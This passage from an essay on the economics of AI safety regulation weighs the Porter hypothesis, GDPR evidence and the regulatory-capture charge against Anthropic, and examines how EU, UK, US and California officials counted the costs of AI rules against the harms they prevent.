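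Some of the savings depend on whether a change is compared with another way of complying or with having no rules. At one plant, 3M spent $60,000 on switching from a solvent to water for coating tablets. The switch saved $15,000 a year in solvent and avoided the need for $180,000 of pollution control equipment. If 3M would have bought that equipment only because of the rules, the switch was a cheap way to comply, but without the rules it would have saved only the solvent and taken four years to pay for itself.

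### The reply from economists

Porter and van der Linde used the Green Lights program to answer the objection that a company interested in profit would have adopted the $3 million process without a rule. In this US government program, companies promised to look for ways to save electricity and received advice in return. Nearly 80% of the lighting upgrades the companies reported paid for themselves within two years, yet they hadn't made them before joining.

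This is good evidence that companies miss profitable savings. But Green Lights was voluntary, so the evidence supports advising companies at least as much as forcing them to act.

Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995), in *Tightening Environmental Standards*, accepted that environmental rules sometimes save a company money but thought such cases were special. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?*, they pointed out that with hundreds of thousands of regulated companies in the United States, it would be hard not to find a few that gained. Officials at Dow and three other companies from Porter and van der Linde's examples told them that environmental protection was a significant net cost. Americans spent $102 billion to control pollution in 1992, and the government put the offsetting savings at less than $2 billion. That estimate may have missed some benefits, such as better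 products, but the savings would have to be about fifty times larger to cover the cost.

More importantly, Palmer and colleagues argued that the value of a cleaner environment to society must justify the costs of environmental programs. A rule that costs companies $100 million and prevents illness that would cost $1 billion is a good rule, even if the companies gain nothing from it.

The two sides disagreed less than it seems. Porter and van der Linde wrote about private costs and deliberately left social benefits aside. They also admitted that innovation can't always cover the whole cost, and said regulation is necessary in those cases to improve the environment.

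The Porter hypothesis also explains why the two forms of the strong win-win claim are hard to reconcile. If companies already do everything that is profitable, a rule can't raise their profits by leading them to something they missed. Someone who says that safety rules pay for themselves is usually implying that companies make mistakes about safety when left to themselves.

### When a profitable change needs a push

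Economists have since found several reasons why a company might need outside pressure to change. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2013) reviews them. A manager may put off a change because the effort comes now and the benefit later. Managers may also exaggerate the cost of new technology to their superiors.

A rule that makes all companies act at once can also leave every one of them better off, even if they are all well run. This can happen when rivals can copy an invention or when buyers cannot tell clean products from dirty ones, and AI safety has both problems. Compulsory testing, for example, could raise every AI developer's profits if it created trust in AI agents that no developer could earn alone.

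The idea that pollution is waste applies less well to AI. It fits reliability, because an AI agent that books the wrong flight wastes computing power and annoys the customer. A rule that made developers count such errors might well lead to a better product. But when a model refuses to help someone design a pathogen, its developer recovers nothing of value, and honest customers don't get a better model.

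Rules against misuse can still make safeguards cheaper. Porter and van der Linde distinguish innovations that improve the product from those that only reduce the cost of complying. Anthropic's classifiers add about 5% to running costs. If a rule led developers to find a way to do the same job for 1%, that would be a large improvement, but the rule would still add 1% to their costs.

### What happened under pollution rules

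Researchers divide the Porter hypothesis into three forms. In the weak form, rules spur innovation, whether or not the company gains from it. In the strong form, the innovation often earns or saves the company more than the rule costs it. In the narrow form, rules that set a goal and let companies choose how to reach it lead to more innovation than rules that prescribe a method. Only the strong form resembles the claim that rules cost business nothing on net.

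The evidence for the weak form is fairly good. An early American study that Ambec and colleagues describe found that a 1% rise in spending on pollution control came with a 0.15% rise in spending on research and development. Later studies linked stricter rules to more patents for environmental technology. *Empirical evaluation of the Porter hypothesis* (Lah and Kotnik, 2025) examined 84 highly cited papers from 2016 to 2022 and found that researchers confirmed the weak form most often, and rejected the strong and narrow forms much more often than the weak form.

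But innovation in one area can come at the expense of another. Dechezleprêtre and Sato, in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, report that when fuel prices rose, carmakers' extra research on clean cars almost completely replaced research on combustion engines. The European carbon market, by contrast, increased low-carbon innovation among regulated companies by 30% compared with similar companies, with no sign that the regulated companies cut other research.

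The strong form has much less support. The largest study Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite used 1.2 million observations of American factories between 1972 and 1993. Counties with dirty air faced much stricter rules than others, so the researchers could compare the two. Polluting factories in the strict counties became 4.8% less productive, meaning they produced less from the same labor, equipment and materials. Almost all of this loss came in the first year.

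A study that measures the costs of regulation immediately will miss savings that take years to appear. Ambec and colleagues describe research on 17 manufacturing sectors in Quebec, where stricter rules lowered productivity in the first year but more than made up for the loss over the next three. Oil refineries around Los Angeles also lost productivity at first but later overtook refineries elsewhere in the United States, despite stricter air pollution rules.

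The most complete test was a survey of more than 4,000 companies in seven industrialized countries that examined each step of the argument. Companies that considered the rules strict innovated more, and this innovation helped their business. But the rules also hurt their business directly, by more than the innovation helped.

*The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined more than 2,000 estimates from 103 publications. The most likely result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more common in studies of regions or countries than in studies of companies or industries, which Cohen and Tubb consider consistent with the strong form. This finding is less useful to a company than to a government, because a country can gain when new companies replace old ones. *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness*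 (Mansouri and Tounsi, 2026), a study of 48 countries, found that environmental taxes raised productivity in developed economies but had limited effects in developing ones.

A company facing a new safety rule should expect it to cost money, though probably less than the company first predicts. Dechezleprêtre and Sato note that meeting an environmental goal usually costs less than expected because companies find better ways to do it. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions* concludes that the rules cost most regulated companies only a small fraction of their total costs, and that the benefits to society, above all in lives saved, appear to be much larger. Palmer and colleagues' argument that benefits to society can justify a rule's costs has held up better than Porter and van der Linde's argument that companies can recover those costs through innovation.

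### Europe's data protection law

Data protection rules may be a closer comparison for AI than pollution rules, because they apply to software companies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, app developers had to ask people's permission before using their data for purposes such as targeted advertising. They also had to let people see, correct and delete their data.

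In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. The researchers then modeled the app market in the long run with and without the law. They estimated that the GDPR reduced both total app use and consumer surplus (what apps are worth to users beyond what they pay) by about a third.

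These losses may be too large to be true. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group, and they think it probably overestimated the number of apps the law drove out. If Google had removed many old or low-quality apps that spring for its own reasons, the figures would look much the same. A good control group is hard to find because the GDPR covers any company that offers apps to people in Europe, wherever it is based.

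The estimate also leaves out the value of the privacy that users gained. NBER reports that European apps became less intrusive, so the law achieved at least part of its purpose. Someone who values privacy highly could accept the loss of many apps. But it is very hard to argue that developers gained more from the law than it cost them.

Janßen and colleagues estimate that people used apps much less after the GDPR. Supporters of AI rules often argue that rules create trust and that trust brings customers. If the GDPR had done this on a large scale, app use should have risen. There may still have been a small gain in trust, because the drop in the number of apps could have masked its effect on use.

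The GDPR also seems to have helped the largest companies for a while. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for advertising, analytics and other tools. In the week after the law took effect, the websites used 15% fewer suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to drop small ones, so the market became 17% more concentrated, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had faded, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

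### How managers react to the prospect of AI rules

*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) tested how businesses that use AI might respond to regulation. The researchers surveyed 1,245 American managers at healthcare, transport and retail businesses with at least 50 employees. Every manager read a short text about AI. A fifth of them read one that mentioned concerns about safety, bias and privacy but no law. The others each read about a proposed general law on AI, the approach of their own industry's regulator, existing laws that apply to AI, or California's privacy law.

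The researchers then asked the managers how many business processes would use AI the following year. The average answer was 3.4. Reading about the general law lowered the number by 0.55, or about 16%. Reading about the industry regulator had no significant effect.

Texts about rules for one industry deterred managers less than texts about general rules, but this may be partly because some of the industry texts described milder rules. Healthcare managers read that a regulator would examine AI products before sale, while transport managers read about a regulator that wanted to remove unnecessary barriers.

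The reminder about existing law reduced planned use at least as much as the proposed law did. Managers apparently hadn't thought much about how they could already be sued over an AI system. If they are holding back because they fear unclear liability, a rule that clearly specifies how to be safe from lawsuits could increase adoption. The experiment didn't test such a rule.

All four texts about law made managers consider safety more important. Managers who read about the general law also planned to devote three percentage points more of their AI budget to strategy, which received about 15% on average. They took most of this from staff training and from buying AI software. The published version of *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues, 2022) describes this as spending on strategy "including ethical issues". But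 the survey question was about strategy that fits the company's overall business strategy and didn't mention ethics, so the planned spending could include paying lawyers to find a way around the law.

The result counts against developers' hope that regulation will bring them customers. It is weaker evidence about certification, because the managers read about their own duties, not about guarantees from their suppliers. In the experiment described earlier, people did bid for a trusted label that protected their data. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* also acknowledges that the managers were only stating their intentions. It suggests that rules might slow innovation among companies that use AI while spurring it among those that make it, and cites the Porter hypothesis.

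More recent figures seem to support the pessimistic view, though they come from ACT, a trade group for app developers that has an interest in lighter regulation. ACT found that 62% of small American technology companies use AI, compared with 50% in the EU and Britain. Nearly 60% of the European and British developers reported delayed launches, and over a third said they had removed or weakened features to comply with rules. American companies may use more AI for other reasons, such as easier access to investment. The gap also isn't a simple measure of the effect of the EU's AI Act, because that law doesn't cover Britain.

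A better test would compare similar companies before and after a rule took effect for only some of them, as the studies of American clean-air rules did. Dechezleprêtre and Sato recommend that governments plan data collection when they design a policy. Lawmakers who expect AI rules to increase trust could follow that advice to test whether they do.

### The charge against Anthropic

A company might support rules because they hurt other companies more. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also said the company was responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging startups.

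Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark about his fear of AI. Clark had called the technology "a real and mysterious creature", according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. He found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

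Regulatory capture usually means that an industry controls its own regulator, but Sacks uses the term for a company winning strict rules that only it can easily meet. Kahn reports that in August 2026 Sacks repeated his claim that Anthropic uses fear to win such rules, and that they would eliminate competition from startups and open-source models.

Ambec and colleagues describe a theory in which environmental rules raise existing companies' profits without any innovation, because the rules limit production or keep newcomers out, and prices rise. A study that finds higher profits after a new rule could therefore support either Porter or Sacks. The effect on customers should show which one is right, since they get better or cheaper products if Porter is right, but pay more and have fewer suppliers if Sacks is.

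### Fixed costs

Rules can favour large companies mainly because many compliance costs are fixed. A safety report takes about as much work for a model with a thousand users as for one with a billion. *Regulations Can Create the Monopolies They're Meant to Prevent*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that this explains why large companies sometimes lobby for regulation.

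Suppose a rule costs every developer $1 million a year, and each has a profit margin of 15% before the rule.

| Yearly revenue | Cost of the rule as a share of revenue | Profit margin after the rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 million | 20% | −5% |
| $50 million | 2% | 13% |
| $500 million | 0.2% | 14.8% |
| $50 billion | 0.002% | 15.0% |

The smallest company now loses money, while the largest company's profit barely falls. If the smallest closes and its customers move to the largest, the rule may even increase the largest company's profit.

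Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite research on how the clean-air rules of 1990 affected the American cement industry. The testing and certification the rules required added $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building a new plant, but they did not raise the cost of producing another ton of cement. Companies that already had plants didn't have to pay the added cost, which protected them from new competitors.

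Opponents of AI rules sometimes exaggerate the burden. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites Harvard Kennedy School research in which a 200% increase in fixed compliance costs turns a startup's 13% margin into a 7% loss. If revenue stays the same, that 20-point drop means the increase equals 20% of revenue. The increase is twice the original cost, so the startup was already spending 10% of its revenue on compliance. According to the same article, California's privacy and cybersecurity rules cost a small business nearly $16,000 a year, which would be 10% of revenue only for a business with about $160,000 in annual revenue.

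The article has a better argument about differences between states. If each state defines its terms differently, a company has to analyze the same AI system again for each state. A small company can bear that fixed cost once, but having to pay it twenty times is a serious problem.

### What size thresholds change

A week after the accusation, Dario Amodei replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). According to The Decoder, he called Anthropic's support for SB 53, the California transparency law, a practical response to the lack of progress in Washington. He said Anthropic wanted a single national standard and that the law affected only companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

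This is a good answer to the concern about startups. A revenue threshold of $500 million would spare the two smallest companies in the table, and a company just above it would lose only 0.2% of its revenue. Few startups could build the models these laws cover anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts five to ten American companies that make the most advanced AI, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so another $1 million for reports won't decide whether a company can afford to join them.

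Many startups build products on Claude, so Anthropic would lose customers if a law ruined them. It has less reason to care about startups that train competing models, but SB 53's threshold protects those too while they are small.

California's threshold only partly answers Sacks's complaint, because he was objecting to state regulation in general and other states don't have to copy the threshold. 404 Media also reports that Anthropic had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. That ban would have prevented the patchwork of laws that startups fear, but without a federal law it would also have left a gap in regulation for a decade.

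The threshold also doesn't help Anthropic's large rivals. Anthropic already published safety policies and test results, so requiring them by law would create little new work for it, while a competitor that had done less would have to catch up. The Decoder reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 openly. If the law protected all large companies from startups, the others would probably have supported it too. Their lack of open support is evidence against the simplest form of Sacks's charge, but it is also what one would expect if the law gave Anthropic an advantage over them.

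That kind of advantage isn't necessarily bad. Porter and van der Linde say one benefit of regulation is that it stops careless companies from gaining on careful ones. The precaution should be judged by whether it protects anyone, and we can't tell that from the motives of the company that asked for it.

Open models are a harder case because a law that required every developer to monitor users would amount to a ban on publishing weights. A revenue threshold, which spares small companies the cost of complying, wouldn't help a large company that wanted to publish weights. Such a ban might be justified for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but for most models it would mainly protect companies that sell access to their own.

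Anthropic's more recent proposals only partly fit the charge. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. This wait would hold back the leaders most and give the companies behind them time to catch up. That is an odd request from a company near the front if its aim is to eliminate competition. But if every leading company slowed down together, each could sell its existing models for longer without facing better ones, much like the polluters in the theory that Ambec and colleagues describe.

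Exempting small companies from regulation is risky because a startup is more likely than a large company to be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes. An exempt startup in that position would have little legal reason to prevent a disaster. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover a startup with a dangerous model and still exempt the thousands of small companies whose products could never do such harm. Reports and tests would be a heavy burden for that startup. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that AI could soon do much of this work, and that a law could be written to take effect only once AI can do it. This would reduce the advantage of large companies, but the public would have to wait for protection until the tools were ready.

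## How governments have counted the gains from AI safety rules

Before adopting a rule, governments usually estimate what it will cost and achieve. For AI rules, officials often add that safety builds trust and that people who trust AI will use it more. This version of the win-win claim appears even in work on the most serious risks. In a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues, a British minister wrote that a shared understanding of what AI can do "will build trust, enable adoption" and help AI bring prosperity.

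Defending AI safety rules by what business gains from them could backfire, because officials may never put a value on the harm the rules prevent. Once people doubt the gains to business, the rules will look like pure cost. Official documents from the EU, the UK, the US federal government and California partly support this hypothesis, but some of them don't fit it at all.

### What the EU counted in 2021

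The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared five policy options, ranging from a voluntary label to compulsory requirements for all AI. The Commission then proposed compulsory requirements for high-risk systems and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

The Commission expected the law to increase the use of AI in two ways. Users would trust AI more and therefore want more of it, and suppliers would find it easier to develop new products because they would know what the law required. The Commission acknowledged that compliance costs would have the opposite effect and that the overall effect on competitiveness would depend on the balance between the two, which it didn't estimate.

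An internal watchdog reviewed two drafts. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) reproduces the draft's list of benefits:

| Benefit | Who receives it | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
| Higher trust and legal certainty | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| Higher uptake of AI | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
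| More beneficial applications | Citizens | Not quantifiable |

According to a note, the two labels differ because officials thought they could in theory calculate the gains to business, given much more data or many assumptions, but could not possibly calculate the gains to citizens. Their view about citizens is reasonable for their example, a violation of a fundamental right, which has no obvious price, but it is wrong for deaths and injuries, which governments routinely value when they regulate cars or chemicals.

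The costs, by contrast, were given in euros, down to an auditor's hourly fee. The board rejected the first draft in December 2020 and approved the second in March 2021. Both times it asked for a clearer account of the costs, but not for an estimate of how much harm the law would prevent.

The assessment includes one very large benefit, in a footnote. Researchers at the European Parliament had estimated that a common EU framework on the ethics of AI could add €294.9 billion to GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030. They compared a common framework with separate national ones, so much of the gain would come from having one set of rules instead of many, and the estimate is little help in judging the value of making AI safer.

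The Commission properly estimated only the costs. It did not count the harm to citizens, and it also left out most of the gains to business.

Trust did influence the Commission's choice. The Commission expected compulsory requirements for all AI to bring greater safety benefits than requirements for high-risk systems alone. But when it compared the options' efficiency, it rejected the wider one because most of the additional systems "do not rely on trust". An industrial system that no consumer sees can still injure a worker, and a test based on trust would not count that injury. The Commission also argued that the additional systems posed little risk, which is a much better reason to exclude them.

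The European Commission has defended AI rules by the harm they prevent as well as by their benefits to business. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) lists lower risks to citizens as the first benefit, ahead of legal certainty for AI providers and customers' trust in companies that use AI. The full assessment discusses recruitment software that is profitable only if its developer doesn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. The Commission accepted that the law could make such a product unprofitable, but wrote that the right to equal treatment should prevail over the lost business.

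### How €500 million became €31 billion

The Commission took its cost estimates from a supporting study led by CEPS, a think tank in Brussels. The study assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, and estimated the cost of meeting each of the law's main requirements:

| Requirement | Cost per system |
| --- | --- |
| Suitable data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 |
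| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Total | €29,277 |

The total is 17% of the development cost. The Commission's own estimate was much lower. It left out the costs of accuracy and robustness, because a company has to make its product work anyway, and of human oversight, because the user pays for it. That left about €10,000. The Commission then assumed that companies already did about a third of the remaining work, which reduced the estimate to between €6,000 and €7,000, or roughly 4% to 5% of the development cost.

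Companies would invest at most about €65 billion in AI in the EU in 2025. If every system had to comply, the cost would be about €3 billion. But the Commission expected only 5% to 15% of systems to count as high-risk, so it estimated the cost at €100 million to €500 million. Checking compliance would add about €100 million.

In July 2021, a think tank published a very different figure. Mueller (2021) estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. He worked for the Center for Data Innovation, which Tech Monitor describes as part of a pro-industry American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF).

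Mueller's total matches 17% of the investment in the higher of the two forecasts that the Commission used. In that forecast, companies would invest about €182 billion in AI in the EU between 2021 and 2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion. CEPS, the think tank behind the supporting study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applies only to high-risk systems, which it assumed would be a tenth of AI systems. That correction alone reduces €31 billion to €3.1 billion. CEPS added that a company with a high-risk system would pay the full 17% only if it had previously done none of what the law required.

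Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, also pointed out that the Commission had caused confusion by leaving some of the supporting study's costs out of its own document. They thought the Center had apparently missed this. Anyone who cites the figures therefore needs to treat the two documents as separate sources.

Mueller had a better argument about small companies. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), he said his figure included the cost of a quality management system, a set of procedures for controlling how a company develops and checks its products. Commission staff replied that most companies making AI already had one, so counting it would be misleading. CEPS put the cost of a new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. A start-up without one would therefore pay more to set it up than to develop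 an average AI system.

The share of high-risk systems was also uncertain. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, doubted the 10% figure because the law's definition was so broad, and asked for a new assessment in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (Voss, 2022). If the share were 30%, the corrected five-year cost would be €9.3 billion. The Commission would then have seriously underestimated the cost, but it would still be less than a third of Mueller's total.

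This whole dispute was about costs. In ITIF's summary of the report, *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), the Center says it left out other costs, such as deterred investment, because it couldn't quantify them. Nobody had a figure for the discrimination or injuries the Act would prevent, so critics could cite the €31 billion cost with no estimate of benefits to set against it, and the Commission could only reply that the true cost was smaller.

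The Commission thought a voluntary label could have no net cost, because companies would apply for it only if they expected to gain. By that reasoning, if trust is worth more to suppliers than the €6,000 to €7,000 that compliance costs, they should be willing to pay for a label without a law. The Commission answered that users trust legal requirements, which they can enforce in court, more than voluntary promises. It also expected the law to keep AI from getting a bad reputation, which would benefit all suppliers. Both answers are plausible, and the second is close to the collective version of the Porter hypothesis. But without an estimate of what the extra trust was worth, nobody could tell whether it covered the cost of compliance.

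### Savings from a delay

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to reduce the burden of regulation by delaying the duties for high-risk systems and simplifying other parts of the AI Act. The final version came into force on July 27, 2026. It moved the start of most of the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and the rest from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

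The Commission estimated that its proposal would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million. It did not carry out a new impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that there were no alternative policies to compare. It expected the law's effect on fundamental rights to stay the same, because the proposal would not change which systems the law covered or what it required of them.

This leaves out the effect of the delay itself. If biased software rejects someone for a job in January 2027, a duty that starts that December doesn't protect them. The Commission had good reason to wait, because the technical standards were late and some countries hadn't yet named the authorities that would enforce the law. Rules that nobody knows how to follow may protect people less than intended. That supports a low estimate of the protection lost, but the Commission gave no estimate at all.

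The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, criticizes the European Commission in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) for calculating savings and calling the result a cost-benefit analysis. Under the Commission's own guidance, officials should assess benefits as well as estimate savings, so that saving money doesn't make a rule less useful.

The think tank gives two examples. The Commission expected companies to save €222.75 million a year because they would no longer have to make sure that their staff understood AI. Governments would encourage training instead, which would cost them something. The Commission also proposed that companies should no longer have to register systems they decide are exempt from the high-risk rules. This would save €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in all. If the authorities needed two more inspectors because these systems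 were not registered, the cost could cancel out the saving.

The European Commission gave a much larger figure in its public announcement, *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). It said the wider package, which also changed laws on data and cybersecurity, could save businesses up to €5 billion by 2029 while upholding Europe's standards of safety and fundamental rights. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) bases this figure on savings of about €1.3 billion a year for three years and €1 billion in one-off savings.

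The same document says that cheaper compliance should bring "a competitive advantage to responsible businesses". The Commission had used the win-win claim in 2021 to support new duties, and four years later it used the claim again while delaying or removing some of them.

This is the clearest case of a safety rule coming to look like a pure cost. When the Commission began to look for savings, it already had a list of what companies spent on compliance, but no figure for what citizens would lose. A better assessment in 2021 might not have prevented the delay, because the AI changes were part of a much larger programme of deregulation, with ten packages in 2025 that covered subjects from the environment to defence.

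One part of the final law also contradicts the hypothesis. The amendment that delayed the high-risk duties also banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. Lawmakers evidently didn't need a commercial argument to protect outsiders from an obvious harm.

Few people liked the compromise. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry found the wider deregulation too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a critic of the original law, calls the AI changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels mainly gave itself more time. *A Digital Omnibus*, Skiotytė's study for a European Parliament committee, distinguishes making a rule simpler to follow from changing how much protection it gives, two things the savings figures do not clearly separate.

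### Britain's measure of trust

In March 2023, the British government published a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed that existing regulators apply five principles, including safety and fairness, to AI in their own fields, with no new AI law at first. The government argued that people who don't trust AI will be reluctant to use it, which reduces demand and holds back innovation.

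The UK government's *UK AI regulation impact assessment* listed the policy's goals as driving growth, increasing public trust and strengthening Britain's position as a global leader in AI. The assessment's examples of how to measure success were investment in small British AI companies, Britain's position in an international ranking, and the proportion of the public who feel positive about AI.

None of these indicators measures harm. An advertising campaign could make the public more positive about AI without making any system safer, and an investigation of a dangerous product could save lives while making the public less positive. The experiments with flattering chatbots showed that people can trust a product because of the fault that harms them.

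The government had commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to study costs and benefits. The annexes, *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance*, criticised the EU's supporting study for calculating only compliance costs. Frontier Economics wanted to include effects on consumers' trust, market uncertainty and small companies.

The main report, Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance*, therefore analyses the effect of customer trust on AI spending quantitatively and harm to consumers qualitatively. Frontier Economics filled the half of the gap in the EU's analysis that concerned money businesses might earn. This fits the hypothesis better than anything in the EU's 2021 assessment. But the consultancy devoted about a dozen pages to consumer harm, so it can hardly have thought the subject unimportant.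 It probably quantified the effect on spending because it had better data on that.

The government later linked safety with growth more directly. Its November 2024 paper, *Assuring a responsible future for AI*, argued that Britain could build a large industry out of AI assurance, which means testing AI systems and checking that they do what their suppliers promise. The paper counted 524 companies in this market, which together added about £1 billion to the economy, and projected that the market could grow to more than £6.5 billion by 2035.

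These figures cover companies that sell AI assurance, whose income is a cost to the businesses that make or use AI. Suppose a bank pays £1 million to have a model tested. If the tests prevent £5 million of losses, the country is better off. If they prevent nothing, the assurance industry is still £1 million larger. The industry may well be worth having, but a government that measures success by the industry's size can't tell how much harm the testing prevents.

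### One argument for opposite policies

American administrations have cited trust in AI and its adoption to support very different policies. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Two days later, Vice President Kamala Harris rejected the "false choice" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. Earlier that year, NIST, the government's standards agency, had published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, arguing that managing them makes AI more trustworthy and so helps build public trust.

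President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later, he signed another order to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. His *AI Action Plan*, published that July, argued that slow adoption was holding the country back, especially in established organisations. It attributed the slow adoption to distrust of AI, complicated regulations, and the lack of clear standards for managing risk.

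Biden's officials could have agreed about the distrust and the missing standards, but they would have disagreed about regulation. The claim that trust increases adoption can't settle that disagreement because it doesn't specify what increases trust. A hospital might hesitate to buy an AI system because nobody has made the supplier test it, which a new rule could fix. It might also hesitate because it can't work out which of several overlapping rules apply, in which case it needs fewer rules.

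The two administrations differed less over the government's own use of AI. In April 2025, Trump's budget office told federal agencies to adopt AI faster, in a memo with "Public Trust" in its title. The memo still required precautions, such as testing before use and keeping humans in charge, for systems that could seriously affect people. Biden's budget office had required similar precautions a year earlier.

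None of these documents estimated how many people AI would harm without the precautions. They didn't have to, because executive orders and strategies don't need a cost-benefit analysis. But this meant the new administration had no official estimate of avoided harm to refute when the policy changed.

### California's two safety bills

The economic argument in California was more direct. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers of these models to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The state could have sued a developer whose lack of care led to mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

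The best argument for the bill was that liability would have made developers pay for a larger share of the harm their models caused to strangers. Complying would also have been fairly cheap compared with training a model. If a safety plan and an audit had cost $2 million, they would have added 2% to the cost of the smallest model covered.

The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who opposed the bill, argued that it would discourage companies from publishing their models, because they might have to answer for what others did with them. She argued that this would hurt start-ups and universities that build on those models, even though the bill didn't cover them directly. An estimate limited to developers' spending on audits and paperwork would miss this harm. OpenAI, another opponent, warned that the bill could slow innovation and drive companies out of the state.

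Anthropic wrote to the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but gave no figure for either. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost, so it might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous and give the public a false sense of security. His objection doesn't fit the hypothesis, because he directly disputed how much harm the bill would prevent rather than arguing about lost profits.

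A year later, he signed SB 53. It requires less, mainly that large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. The governor's office said the law would help build public trust and continue to encourage innovation. But the law defines the harm it addresses as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

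A developer that breaks SB 53 can owe up to $1 million per violation, only 0.1% of the smallest property loss that the law counts as a catastrophe. The penalty is for secrecy and broken commitments, and victims can still sue under ordinary law. SB 53 therefore works mainly by giving outsiders information, and its benefits depend on whether they use it.

### A California agency that did count harm

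The most important exception to the hypothesis also comes from California, where the California Privacy Protection Agency wrote rules on privacy risk assessments, cybersecurity audits, and businesses' use of automated systems to make important decisions about people. State law requires a detailed economic assessment of major regulations. In 2024, the agency estimated that the package would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year and produce benefits of about $1.5 billion that year, rising to $66.3 billion in 2036.

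The benefits that the agency quantified came from lower losses to cybercrime, some of which would have fallen on businesses and some on their customers. The agency gave no comparable figure for people whom an automated system wrongly refuses a job or a loan. There are official statistics on cybercrime losses, but hardly anyone records how much people lose when an algorithm makes a wrong decision about them. The agency's figures therefore mostly leave out the harm that the rules on automated decisions address.

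The agency's forecast has benefits growing from $1.5 billion to $66.3 billion in the nine years to 2036, or about 52% a year. A small change in that growth rate would greatly change the 2036 total. Business groups attacked the rules as too expensive despite the projected benefits, and the agency narrowed them before adopting them in 2025, which cut its estimate of the first-year cost by more than half.

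These documents suggest a more modest version of the hypothesis, that officials leave harm uncounted mainly because it is hard to count, even when they defend a rule on moral grounds. Promising gains to business makes the omission easier to overlook, because the document still seems to contain a benefit. When officials do put a figure on avoided harm, opponents who challenge it have to explain why it is wrong.

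### Putting a value on a disaster that doesn't happen

Officials could value a safety rule by the harm it prevents and treat any gain to business as a bonus. American regulators already use a method for this when they regulate roads, medicines and pollution.

Governments start with what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation sets it at about $13 million.

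Suppose an AI rule reduces the chance of a disaster that would kill one million people by 0.1 percentage points. On average, that saves 1,000 lives:

*0.001 × 1,000,000 × $13 million = $13 billion*

A rule with that effect would be worth adopting at any cost below $13 billion, even if it didn't increase any company's sales.

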